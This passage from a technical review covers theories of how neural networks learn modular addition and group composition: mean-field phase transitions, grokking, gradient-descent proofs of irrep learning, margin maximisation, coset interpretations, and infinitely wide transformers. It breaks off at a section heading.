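where k and l count turns around the ring. Multiplication by q turns mode (k, l) into mode (qk, ql), so these two modes have the same eigenvalue. For P = 401, the kernel has about 26 billion entries. The shifts reduce them to 160,801 eigenvalues, and the multiplications leave at most 403 different ones. All the modes (k, k) with k ≠ 0, which are waves in a + b, share a single eigenvalue λ.

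The target contains only these modes:

y_c(a, b) = (1/P) Σ exp(2πik(a + b − c)/P), with the sum running over k = 1, …, P − 1

If c is the right answer, all P − 1 terms equal 1 and the result is 1 − 1/P. Otherwise the terms add up to −1 and the result is −1/P. Since Q multiplies every part of the target by the same λ, the regression formula of the mean-field limit becomes

f̄ = λ/(λ + σ²) · y

The remaining error is therefore e·y, where e = σ²/(λ + σ²) is a single number between 0 and 1 that replaces the 64 million unknowns. At e = 1 the network has learned nothing, and at e = 0 its average output matches the target exactly.

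### Why the lazy kernel needs most of the table

In the lazy limit, the neurons keep their Gaussian weights, and the entries of Q take only three values. A pair of numbers has similarity 12σ_a² with itself, 6σ_a² with a pair that shares only its first or only its second number, and 4σ_a² with any other pair. The sum 10 + 3 is therefore as similar to 9 + 5 as it is to 9 + 4, even though only 9 + 4 has the same answer.

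This kernel also stays the same when we multiply a and b by two different numbers. This extra symmetry gives the same eigenvalue to all (P − 1)² modes with k and l both nonzero. The target uses only P − 1 of these modes, but the kernel weights them all equally. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the kernel needs a number of examples proportional to P², in effect the entire addition table.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi et al. (2024) reach a similar conclusion for ordinary gradient descent. While training still resembles a kernel method, the network must be trained on a constant fraction of all pairs to do well on the others. They also prove that networks with squared activations generalise from far fewer pairs if they fit the training data with bounded weights. In their experiments, the networks left the kernel regime only after overfitting.

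### A separate problem for each frequency

Expanding a neuron's activation gives w(a)² + v(b)² + 2w(a)v(b). Only the last term depends on both a and b, so only it can overlap with the target. If w contains a wave of frequency k with phase φ_a, and v contains a wave of the same frequency with phase φ_b, their product contains a wave in a + b with phase φ_a + φ_b. A frequency that appears in only one of w and v doesn't contribute to the overlap.

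Let A_k stand for the strength of frequency k in w (a quarter of the wave's squared amplitude), and B_k for its strength in v. Apart from the constant parts of the weights, the neuron's action is

S = P Σ [(A_k + B_k)/2 − u e² A_k B_k], with u = 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴)

and the sum running over k = 1, …, P − 1. As in the general formula, the first part comes from weight decay and the second from the remaining error. Products of different frequencies cancel when we add up the contributions of all P answers, so a problem with 802 weights splits into small problems with two strengths each.

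The phase angles do not appear in S, so φ_a and φ_b are independent and uniform around the circle. Given the input weights, a neuron's average output weight for answer c is proportional to the overlap between its activation and the error for c, which gives a wave in c with phase angle φ_a + φ_b. Gromov had imposed this relation between the phases by hand to construct a network that solves the task, and found that trained networks approximately satisfied it. When φ_a = φ_b, the output phase is twice the input phase, which is the doubling that Yip and colleagues observed.

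If A_k and B_k are both large, their product outweighs their sum, and the action S falls without limit. Ordinary weight decay is too weak to prevent this with a squared activation, so Rubin and colleagues add the penalty (γP/6) Σ (A_k³ + B_k³). They chose this form because it keeps the frequencies separate, whereas a more natural penalty on the sixth power of each weight would mix them. They report qualitatively similar results for the sixth-power penalty, using a further approximation.

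At the minima of the action, A_k and B_k are equal. If z is their common value, the action of one frequency, divided by P, is

s(z) = z − gz² + γz³/3, with g = ue²

There is always a minimum at z = 0, where s = 0. Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − 2gz + γz² = 0, so a second minimum appears at z = (g + √(g² − γ))/γ once g exceeds √γ. For γ = 0.0001:

| g | Position of second minimum | s at second minimum |
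|---|---|---|
| below 0.0100 | none | – |
| 0.0105 | 137 | 25.6 |
| 0.0115 | 173 | about 0 |
| 0.0125 | 200 | −33.3 |

The probability of a strength z is proportional to exp(−P·s(z)). With P = 401, a strength whose s is lower by 0.1 is about 10¹⁷ times more likely. Averages over the neurons therefore depend almost entirely on the deepest minimum of s, so we can use the saddle-point approximation, which replaces the integrals with the values at that minimum. A second minimum matters only if its s is within about 1/P of the lowest.

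### First-order transitions and mixed populations

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system when a control parameter, such as temperature or volume, passes a certain value. In a continuous transition, the order parameter moves gradually away from its old value. In a first-order transition, a separate minimum forms some distance away, and the order parameter jumps to it when that minimum becomes the deepest. The table above shows a first-order transition, because the preferred strength jumps from 0 to about 173.

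But the neurons cannot all jump at once. If they did, λ would rise and the error e would fall, which would lower g = ue². The second minimum would then lie above the first, and the neurons would return to zero.

Water vapour behaves similarly when we compress it at constant temperature. At a certain volume, droplets start to form. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and the liquid would evaporate again, so vapour and liquid coexist, and further compression increases the share of liquid. In the network, just enough neurons move to the second minimum to keep the two minima equally deep.

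Rubin and colleagues call the three resulting learning phases Gaussian feature learning and Gaussian mixture feature learning I and II. The word "mixture" refers to a distribution with several peaks, each of them approximately Gaussian. They calculated where the changes occur for P = 401, N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001:

| Learning phase | Strength of a given frequency | Noise σ² |
|---|---|---|
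| Gaussian | near zero in nearly all neurons | above about 0.227 |
| Mixed (I) | near zero in some neurons, large in others | about 0.227 to 0.175 |
| Specialised (II) | large in nearly all neurons | below about 0.175 |

Lowering the noise increases u, much as adding data would. The error e stays at 1 until the mixed learning phase begins, then falls to about 0.7 by the end of that phase. They regard this 30% drop over a short range of noise as a form of grokking. A rough calculation gives a similar drop of about a quarter. While the two minima are equally deep, ue² is constant, and u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, so e must fall in proportion to σ².

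The lower threshold is less certain than the upper one. The appendix's final formula for λ omits a factor of 4P² (about 640,000 here) that follows from an earlier step of the same derivation. The full formula is λ = 4P²σ_a²⟨A_kB_k⟩. For Gaussian weights, where A_k and B_k both average 1/P, it gives 4σ_a², which matches the lazy kernel above. Restoring the factor barely changes where the mixed learning phase begins, but a much smaller share of specialised neurons would then remove the same amount of error, so the phase would continue well below 0.175.

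### The cubic target

Rubin and colleagues applied the same approach to a second task and tested the results on trained networks. The inputs are lists of d = 150 Gaussian numbers, and the target is

y = w*·x + ε[(w*·x)³ − 3w*·x], with ε = −0.3

where w* is a fixed direction. The bracket is a cubic function with its linear part removed, so the two parts of the target are uncorrelated. The networks have an S-shaped activation, the error function. The order parameter is the overlap w·w* between a neuron's weights and the target direction. This task has two unknown error sizes, one for the linear part and one for the cubic part.

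The theory again predicts a first-order transition. The control parameter is u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN), where n is the number of training examples. Below u ≈ 30.2, the action has one minimum, at zero overlap. At u ≈ 30.2, two more minima, at overlaps near 1 and −1, become equally deep. With n = 3,000, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/N, the transition should occur at σ² ≈ 0.18.

They generated 50 random training sets and trained at least four networks on each, for a total of 200 networks. Each network made 360,000 passes through its data, at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.3. Together the networks had 140,000 neurons, enough to estimate even small probabilities. The negative logarithm of the measured distribution of w·w* closely followed the predicted action. The cubic part began to appear in the networks' output around σ² = 0.18, and the change became sharper when the researchers scaled up the whole system. They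 tested noise levels 0.05 apart, so the experiment shows only that the transition lies between 0.15 and 0.2. The theory is less reliable beyond the transition, because it computes the two error sizes under assumptions that are valid up to that point.

In the lazy limit, a network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The trained networks began to learn it at 3,000, because they could first find w* from the linear part, as in Ringel's similar example. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed grows like d instead of d³, but have not proved it.

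A further experiment trained networks on only 600 examples, few enough for training and test error to differ. It used 50 networks, 7 million passes, widths of 2,800, 1,400 and 700, and a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2). As the width decreased, two new minima appeared in the measured action and became deeper. At a width of 700, the test loss hardly changed or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. The networks also kept improving on the cubic part of the test data after their progress on the training data had slowed.

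Narrower networks learned more here because σ_a² was the same at every width. This makes the control parameter u proportional to 1/N, so widening the network moves it towards the lazy limit. Under mean-field scaling, σ_a² and σ² would shrink as N grows, and u would not change.

### How complete the solution is

Vaintrob and Greenspan present the modular addition result as the main success of mean-field theory. They say it is a complete explanation, in a statistical sense, of what each neuron does and has been "experimentally verified to extremely high precision". They also say it predicts the fraction of the data at which the network starts to generalise.

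These claims go further than the published tests. Rubin and colleagues trained networks only on the cubic target. For modular addition, they solved the equation for e numerically and called the results numerical simulations. They checked the predicted weights against the cosine waves that Gromov found. The two agree, but this is weaker evidence than a measured distribution of weights, and Gromov trained the networks without noise. The cubic experiments support the general method, including the mixture of neurons, but not the thresholds calculated for P = 401.

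The calculation also doesn't vary the fraction of the data used for training, since the training set is the whole addition table. For the cubic target, the theory replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation removes the difference between training and test data. In the modular calculation, the network hasn't memorised any answers before the transition, and its error is as large on pairs it has seen as on any others. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, memorised its training pairs first.

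Because the added penalty leaves the frequencies independent, one neuron can contain several of them, and in the specialised learning phase it would contain nearly all 200. In He and colleagues' trained network, by contrast, each neuron had one frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with squared activations and at least 4(P − 1) neurons. If such a network maximises its margin, each neuron has exactly one frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong answer for weights of a given size. A penalty that makes frequencies compete within a neuron might give the same result under Bayesian training, but the published solution does not show this.

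The solution also treats all frequencies equally, because the multiplication symmetry exchanges them. This matches He and colleagues' network, which used every frequency, but not Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used only five. The solution assumes a squared activation, so it doesn't cover the nearly square input waves of the ReLU networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*.

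The theory becomes exact only in the limit where P and the width N both grow, with N growing like P⁴, so doubling P means multiplying N by 16. The paper gives no estimate of the error at P = 401 and N = 1,000, which could only be measured by training networks of this size.

As Vaintrob and Greenspan point out, the result is unusual because the Fourier modes, the matching frequencies and the relation between the phase angles all follow from the equations, without anyone inspecting a trained network. This is a strong argument for the method, even though the predicted distribution of weights has not yet been tested directly.

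### Is grokking a first-order transition?

A sudden rise in accuracy is not enough to establish a phase transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the change has to become sharper as some measure of size increases, and that grokking experiments usually have no such large-size limit. It also recommends an order parameter other than test accuracy, since accuracy is what the transition is supposed to explain.

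In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment, training two-layer transformers of fixed width on modular addition. They used P as the measure of size and the fraction of pairs in the training set as the control parameter. They recorded the hidden activations on unseen pairs and divided the variance in the five strongest directions by the variance in all the others. Their order parameter, m, is the logarithm of this ratio. It is large when a few directions dominate, as they do when the network represents numbers by a small number of waves.

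The first round covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination. As P increased, the rise in m became steeper. For each combination they also calculated the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the averages run over the 50 starts. U describes the shape of the distribution of m. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A second round, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, moved the estimate to 0.418 and reduced the spread of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.

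Bi and colleagues then asked whether the change would stay gradual however large P became. If so, the largest variation in m between random starts should level off as P grows, whereas at a phase transition it should keep growing as a power of P. Power-law growth fitted better, by 11.4 points in the first round and 16.8 in the second on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. This is substantial support for a transition, but they tested only one formula for levelling off, and the second round had only six values of P.

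The experiment did not settle whether the transition is first-order. At a first-order transition, U should have a clearly negative minimum in large systems, and the values of m from the random starts should form two groups. In the first round, the minimum extrapolated to about zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, it was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, but the values of m formed a single group in every case. Because U contains the fourth power of m, a few extreme runs can make it strongly negative, so without a second group the negative values are weak evidence of a first-order transition.

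The single group is also weak evidence against Rubin and colleagues. In their mixed learning phase, the two groups are neurons within the same network. Every sufficiently wide network should contain nearly the same share of specialised neurons, so a quantity measured on whole networks need not divide into two groups. The error e also falls from 1 without a jump, starting at the transition and continuing as the noise decreases. A closer test would train networks on modular addition under the theory's conditions and plot the strength of one frequency across all their neurons, as Rubin and colleagues did with the overlap in the cubic task.

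Bi and colleagues discuss another account of the sudden rise, in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass towards equilibrium, without a phase transition. They think the shared crossing point and the sharpening with P fit a transition better. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead looks for self-organised criticality, in which a system drives itself to the edge of an abrupt change, as in some models of earthquakes. Its XOR experiment uses the same four inputs for training and evaluation, so the abrupt change there cannot be delayed generalisation.

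Most reports of grokking describe a change over training time, but this solution describes only the settled distribution. A first-order transition could connect the two. Near such a transition, a system can remain in its old state long after a better one exists, because it must cross the barrier between the two minima. The equations for e do not give the length of this delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) studies the delay directly and identifies the overall size of the weights as a control parameter that causally affects it. This effect could exist whether or not the final state changes through a first-order transition.

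## Why gradient descent finds irreps in group tasks

Rubin and colleagues' solution does not show how the weights change during training or why trained neurons usually contain a single frequency. To explain both, theorists have analysed gradient descent directly and extended the problem from modular addition to all finite groups.

In the group composition task, a network receives two elements g₁ and g₂ of a finite group and must output their product g₁g₂. Modular addition is this task for a cyclic group. In other groups, the order of the elements can matter. For example, rotating a triangle by a third of a turn and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first.

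Some irreps of such a group are not single waves. In an irrep of dimension d, each element g acts as a d × d matrix ρ(g), and multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the elements, so ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂) = ρ(g₁g₂). The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. For example, the six symmetries of a triangle have irreps of dimension 1, 1 and 2, and the 120 permutations of five objects have irreps of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Every finite group has a Fourier transform, which turns a list of weights, one for each element, into one d × d matrix of coefficients for each irrep of dimension d.

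### The energy that each neuron climbs

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyse Gromov's squared-activation architecture for any finite group. Each neuron adds

(s/N) · r(g) · [w(g₁) + v(g₂)]²

to the score of answer g. The lists w, v and r contain the neuron's weights for the first element, the second element and the answer. They start at independent random points on a sphere of radius 1. The number s sets the neuron's strength.

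The network trains on the complete composition table with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. Training has two stages. In the first, gradient descent with infinitely small steps changes the directions of w, v and r but not their lengths, while s stays fixed at a small value. In the second, the directions stay fixed and s grows.

When s is small, all scores are near zero, so the network gives nearly the same probability to every answer. Gradient descent then raises the score of the right answer relative to the average score. Up to a constant factor, each neuron therefore climbs the energy

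Ω = Σ w(g₁) v(g₂) [r(g₁g₂) − r̄]

where the sum runs over all pairs and r̄ is the average of r. As in Rubin and colleagues' calculation, the squares w(g₁)² and v(g₂)² drop out, because each depends on only one of the two elements.

Ω contains the weights of only one neuron. Neurons influence one another through the remaining error, but in the first stage the network's output is still so small that this error is nearly equal to the target. Each neuron can therefore be studied alone, and the results for this stage hold at any width.

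In the Fourier basis, Ω splits into one term per irrep. For modular addition, suppose that the waves of frequency k in w, v and r have amplitudes A, B and C and phase angles φ_a, φ_b and ψ. Their contribution to Ω is proportional to

A·B·C·cos(φ_a + φ_b − ψ)

Gradient ascent on the energy therefore moves ψ towards φ_a + φ_b, the relation between the phase angles found in trained networks. For a larger irrep, the product of amplitudes becomes d·tr(R*VW). Here W, V and R are the coefficient matrices of w, v and r, R* is the conjugate transpose of R, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

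### Why a single irrep wins

Because each list has a fixed norm, one frequency can grow only if others shrink. Suppose that a neuron has two frequencies with aligned phases, and that each frequency has the same amplitude in all three lists. If we scale the energy so that its largest possible value is 1, two equal frequencies give 2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71, whereas putting all the weight on one frequency gives 1.

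Gradient ascent on this energy changes each amplitude α at the rate α² − Ωα. The relative growth rate is α − Ω, so the larger amplitude always grows faster relative to its size. Starting with a lead of 10%, the equations give:

| Time | Larger amplitude divided by smaller | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.9 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 5.2 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 7.6 | 100 | 1.00 |

An exact tie would last forever, but a random start produces one with probability zero. He and colleagues turn this idea into a proof for every finite group. They list all the points where the energy's gradient vanishes and show that a random start almost never leads to most of them. Some can be reached only if w, v and r start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep. At others, including ties, a small change in the weights can raise the energy, and the set of starting points that lead to them has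 zero volume. The remaining points have positive energy and contain only one irrep and its complex conjugate, which real weights always include.

The theorem describes training in the limit of infinite time under a simplified loss, in which the network gives exactly equal probability to all answers. A separate bound limits how far the real training path can be from the simplified one. Training under the simplified loss takes a time proportional to 1/s to come within a given distance of its end point. By then, the bound on the squared distance between the two paths is proportional to s. So for a given start and any desired degree of convergence, a small enough s keeps the real path close to the simplified one until the simplified one has converged that far.

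For modular addition, the starting weights determine which frequency dominates. In their earlier paper on that task, He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the dominant frequency tends to start with a large amplitude and nearly aligned phase angles. The later paper proves exponentially fast convergence for commutative groups, where the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. However, it analyses phase alignment only in a neuron that already has a single irrep, and competition between irreps only in a neuron whose phase angles are already aligned.

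These training conditions are more restrictive than ordinary gradient descent, but the patterns also appear without them. The earlier networks used ReLUs and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent with weight decay, and developed single-frequency neurons too. When trained on only part of the addition table, these networks first memorised that part through a distorted version of the same competition. Weight decay then removed the remaining noise in two further stages. The new theorems assume the complete table, so they do not cover this case.

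### Rank-one alignment

In an irrep with d > 1, the coefficient matrices W, V and R have d² entries each. The theorem proves that all three become rank one, meaning each is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. When the matrices are aligned, the energy contains the sum of the cubes of their singular values (the strengths of their independent components), while their fixed lengths limit the sum of the squares. As in the competition between frequencies, the energy is therefore highest when only one component is nonzero.

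The matrices also fit together across the layers: R is a positive multiple of VW, W of V*R, and V of RW*. For an irrep with real matrices, this means that three vectors p, q and t determine all the neuron's weights:

w(g₁) ∝ p·ρ(g₁)q, v(g₂) ∝ q·ρ(g₂)t, r(g) ∝ p·ρ(g)t

The vector q appears in both input lists. Squaring the neuron's input produces the product of w(g₁) and v(g₂). If we add this product over d neurons whose q vectors point along the d coordinate axes, we get

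Σ (p·ρ(g₁)q)(q·ρ(g₂)t) = p·ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂)t = p·ρ(g₁g₂)t

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum over an inner index, and each neuron supplies one term of that sum. When d = 1, the vectors are numbers and the alignment reduces to the relation between phase angles.

He et al. tested the theorem on a group with 21 elements, which has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. In the first stage, each of the 20 neurons they display concentrated on one irrep and its conjugate. The ratio of the second singular value to the first fell towards zero, and the matrices aligned as predicted. The network reached perfect accuracy in this stage, although its loss hardly changed. In the second stage, the strength s grew like the logarithm of time and the loss dropped towards zero.

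### How random starts produce a majority vote

A neuron with one irrep cannot solve the task alone. For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, He et al. prove that the neurons spread evenly over all irreps except the constant one, and their phase angles spread evenly around the circle. The proof assumes that both inputs have the same weights, w = v.

The even spread follows from symmetries of the starting distribution and the energy. The starting distribution favours no phase angle, and shifting a neuron's input phase angle by any amount and its output phase angle by twice that amount leaves the energy unchanged. All final phase angles are therefore equally likely. Exchanging two frequencies also changes neither the starting distribution nor the energy, so each frequency is equally likely to become dominant.

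Each neuron then casts a biased vote. For inputs a and b, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

2cos(k(a+b−c)) + cos(k(2a−c)) + cos(k(2b−c)) + terms that depend on its phase angle

Averaging over the phase angles removes the last terms. Adding up the cosines over all frequencies then separates the answers. With 15 elements, there are seven frequencies, and Σ cos(kx) is 7 when x = 0 and −0.5 otherwise. If a and b differ, the totals are:

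| Answer | Total vote |
|---|---|
| a + b | 13 |
| 2a | 5.5 |
| 2b | 5.5 |
| any other | −2 |

The false peaks at 2a and 2b, seen earlier for P = 23, come from the shared input weights. If the two inputs had independent phase angles, as in Rubin and colleagues' solution, the terms behind these peaks would also average to zero. A network with 15 elements, 1,024 neurons and separate input weights showed the predicted even spread over frequencies and phase angles.

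Width matters for this vote because a narrow network may cover the frequencies and phase angles unevenly. If the infinitely wide network always ranks the right answer first, the second stage can bring the loss to zero with a number of neurons proportional to the logarithm of the group's size. But the constant of proportionality depends on the right answer's lead, which may shrink as the group grows. The proof also assumes that all neurons have the same strength.

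For groups in which the order matters, perfect accuracy at infinite width has experimental support but no proof. In networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, the larger irreps ended up with more neurons, even though the highest energy that an irrep of dimension d allows falls as 1/√d, which might be expected to favour small irreps. He and colleagues attribute this to the random start, in which an irrep of dimension d receives on average d²/24 of each list's squared length, or 9/24 for dimension 3 and 1/24 for dimension 1.

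### The earlier explanation by maximum margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues had already reached the same energy by a different argument in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). They asked which weights of a given total size have the largest margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead on any input. An earlier theorem connects this question to training by showing that, as regularisation becomes very weak, the weights with the lowest regularised loss approach the largest possible margin.

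The worst-case lead is hard to work with, so Morwani and colleagues first averaged the lead over all inputs and wrong answers. This average splits into one contribution per neuron. For modular addition, each contribution is a sum over frequencies of the product of three Fourier coefficients, one from each list of weights. This sum is the energy Ω up to a constant. For weights of limited size, it is largest when all three lists contain the same single frequency. Morwani and colleagues then combined such neurons into a network that has the same lead on every input, so its average and worst-case leads are equal. Other networks can fit the whole table with mixed frequencies, but their margins are smaller.

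The proof also covers some groups whose irreps can all be written as real matrices. One is the group of permutations of five objects, for which the proof requires at least 1,190 neurons. For these groups, each neuron in a network with the largest margin uses a single irrep, and together the neurons use every irrep except the constant one. For other groups with real irreps, each neuron still uses a single irrep, but some nonconstant irreps may be missing.

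In these proofs, the size of the weights is the sum of the cubed lengths of each neuron's combined weights. Cubing suits a neuron whose output grows eightfold when all its weights double, but ordinary weight decay sums squares. In experiments with the cubed penalty and a squared activation, almost all the weight in each neuron went to one frequency. With ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, about 90% did.

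The argument identifies the best end point of training but does not show that gradient descent reaches it. It also does not predict how long training takes or which neuron will learn which irrep. He and colleagues partly answer these questions, under their own assumptions about the loss and initialization.

### Composing longer sequences

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks trained to multiply a sequence of m group elements. They encode each element as a rearranged copy of a fixed list of numbers x. The weights start extremely close to zero, and the loss is the squared error.

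With such a start, most neurons stay near zero for a long time. While they do, they turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error. Eventually a group of neurons aligned with one irrep grows quickly, the loss drops, and the remaining neurons turn towards what is left. The network therefore learns one irrep at a time. The next irrep to be learned is the one with the highest score,

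‖x̂‖^(m+1) / (C·d)^((m−1)/2)

where ‖x̂‖ is the strength of that irrep in x, and C is 1 for irreps with real matrices and 2 for the others. Strong components of the input come first. If all components are equally strong, small irreps come first, and their advantage grows with the length of the sequence. For the symmetries of a triangle, the score of the one-dimensional irrep is 1.4 times that of the two-dimensional one for m = 2 and 4 times for m = 5.

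In experiments on this group, the delay between learning the two irreps grew with m. Marchetti and colleagues also increased the size of the starting weights with m, so the delays at different values of m are not directly comparable. The theory assumes that neurons stay aligned with their irrep after they start to grow, which was approximately true in the experiments.

This order is compatible with the larger irreps' success in He and colleagues' networks. For m = 2 and equally strong components, the score is proportional to 1/√(C·d), as is the highest energy an irrep allows in He and colleagues' analysis. A small irrep can therefore make its neurons grow sooner, even though a random start steers more neurons towards large irreps.

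Sequence length also affects how many neurons the network needs. To multiply two numbers, a network with a squared activation can use

z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]/4

which takes two neurons. A product of m numbers takes 2^(m−1) neurons with the activation z^m, and no smaller number is enough. Marchetti and colleagues avoid this growth by multiplying only two elements at a time. A recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step, can multiply the running product by the next element. A network with several hidden layers can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. For addition modulo 11, their constructions need:

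| Sequence length | One hidden layer: neurons | Recurrent network: neurons and steps | Several layers: neurons in the first, number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30, 1 step | 30, 1 layer |
| 4 | 200 | 30, 3 steps | 60, 2 layers |
| 8 | 5,760 | 30, 7 steps | 120, 3 layers |
| 16 | 2,785,280 | 30, 15 steps | 240, 4 layers |

The experiments covered 2,205 networks with one hidden layer, trained on cyclic groups with varying group size, network width and sequence length (from 2 to 6). The width needed for a nearly perfect solution grew roughly as the formula predicts, and somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions. The evidence for deeper networks is weaker, because the constructions show only that efficient solutions exist. In one experiment, recurrent networks learned irreps one at a time, and the weights that carry information between steps mostly kept the irreps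 separate, as in the construction.

### Irreps or cosets?

Researchers disagreed about what trained networks compute. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply irrep matrices. In their account, the embeddings store ρ(g₁) and ρ(g₂), the hidden layer computes ρ(g₁g₂), and the score of answer g is the trace of ρ(g₁g₂g⁻¹), which is largest when g is the right answer. For the cyclic group, this is the clock algorithm.

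Chughtai et al.'s main network learned to combine permutations of five objects. Two irreps, of dimension 1 and 4, accounted for nearly all of its embeddings, and their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Other networks used other irreps and learned them in a different order, so Chughtai et al. concluded that networks share a general method but not its details. The theory of He et al. attributes some of this variation to random initialization, but it doesn't explain why a network would use only two of the six available irreps.

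Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found a different pattern in the hidden layer, where the input from each permutation to nearly every neuron took only a few values. Permutations with the same value formed a coset, the set made by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 2 form a coset with 24 elements.

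One of their examples is a neuron that helps check whether g₁g₂, meaning g₂ followed by g₁, moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Suppose g₂ moves this object to position j, and g₁ moves the object in position i to position 1. The combined permutation passes the check exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 6 − 2i from g₁ and 2j − 6 from g₂, which add up to 2(j − i), so with a ReLU it is active when j > i. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active when j < i, so both are inactive only when the combined permutation passes. The 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

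This neuron also fits the irrep account. The five values of 6 − 2i add up to zero, which places the neuron's weights in the four-dimensional irrep that Chughtai and colleagues found. The weights even have the rank-one form, with p marking position 1, t marking position 5 and q containing the five values. (The second list has the opposite sign, which the output weights can compensate for.)

The logits do not distinguish the two accounts either. If a network scores each candidate permutation by the number of objects it moves to the right position, the correct one scores 5 and any other at most 3. The trace in the four-dimensional irrep is this score minus 1, so both accounts predict the same pattern. The good fit to the logits therefore supports the irreps but does not rule out cosets.

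The hidden neurons give better evidence, because Stander and colleagues found that each one receives only a few distinct values across the 120 permutations, whereas arbitrary vectors p, q and t could give it a different value for each. Cosets therefore describe the individual neurons more precisely, while irreps describe the part of the weight space that these neurons occupy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' compact proofs also support combining the two accounts, since neither earlier explanation gave a useful accuracy bound alone. Marchetti and colleagues note that the combined explanation's central claim is essentially equivalent to the rank-one form. However, the theorem by He and colleagues leaves p, q and t free, so it does not explain why training leads to vectors that produce cosets.

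### Approximate cosets in modular addition

When P is prime, the cyclic group of order P has only trivial subgroups, so modular addition has no nontrivial exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers to which a neuron gives almost the same value. On a twelve-hour clock, a neuron with a frequency of four turns gives the same value to 0, 3, 6 and 9, which form an exact coset. With five turns, the hours 0, 5 and 10 map to the nearby angles 0°, 30° and 60°, so they form an approximate coset.

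They propose that all networks for modular addition use one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets us find a number modulo 91, for example, from its remainders modulo 7 and 13, because only one number modulo 91 belongs to both corresponding cosets. The networks would similarly find the answer where several approximate cosets overlap. The clock and the pizza would then be two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

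McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, and a large majority of the networks kept their accuracy. This supports describing the inputs as waves, but it is weaker evidence for the algorithm, because any ReLU neuron with a cosine-shaped input is active on an approximate coset. A more specific result is that networks at P = 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks for all groups, but they tested only cyclic groups and rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

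McCracken and colleagues' experiments also help explain why some networks use every frequency and others only a few. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned about P/2 frequencies, as the theories of He and colleagues and of Morwani and colleagues predict. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a number that grows logarithmically with P. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had a trainable embedding and used five key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the embedding has this effect, and the gradient-flow theorems do not cover networks with one.

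## Infinitely wide transformers and the reordering of tokens

The symmetries of the group tasks come from the arithmetic that determines the answers. Transformers also have a symmetry that comes from their architecture, because they apply the same weights to the token (a word or part of a word) at every position in the sequence. In *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) used this symmetry to predict how many examples an infinitely wide transformer needs to learn a given function.

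### The Gaussian-process limit of a transformer

An attention head scores every pair of positions in a sequence and turns the scores into weights, usually with the softmax function, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at each position is a weighted average of the vectors at all positions.

Lavie and colleagues studied a network with one attention layer with many heads, followed by one hidden layer. The network receives L context tokens and one final token, and predicts the next token at the final position. Lavie and colleagues let the number of heads and the length of the vectors inside each head go to infinity. Jiri Hron and colleagues had proved in 2020 that the outputs of random transformers form a Gaussian process in this limit. Noisy training therefore becomes regression with a fixed kernel, as in the lazy limit of simpler networks.

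The number of heads has to grow because only averaging over many heads, not lengthening the vectors, removes the randomness of a head's scores. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) finds that with a fixed number of heads, the outputs do not become Gaussian even at infinite width, and that this case differs significantly from the limit of infinitely many heads. The Gaussian-process theory is therefore less accurate for transformers with few heads.

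### Why the kernel ignores a common reordering

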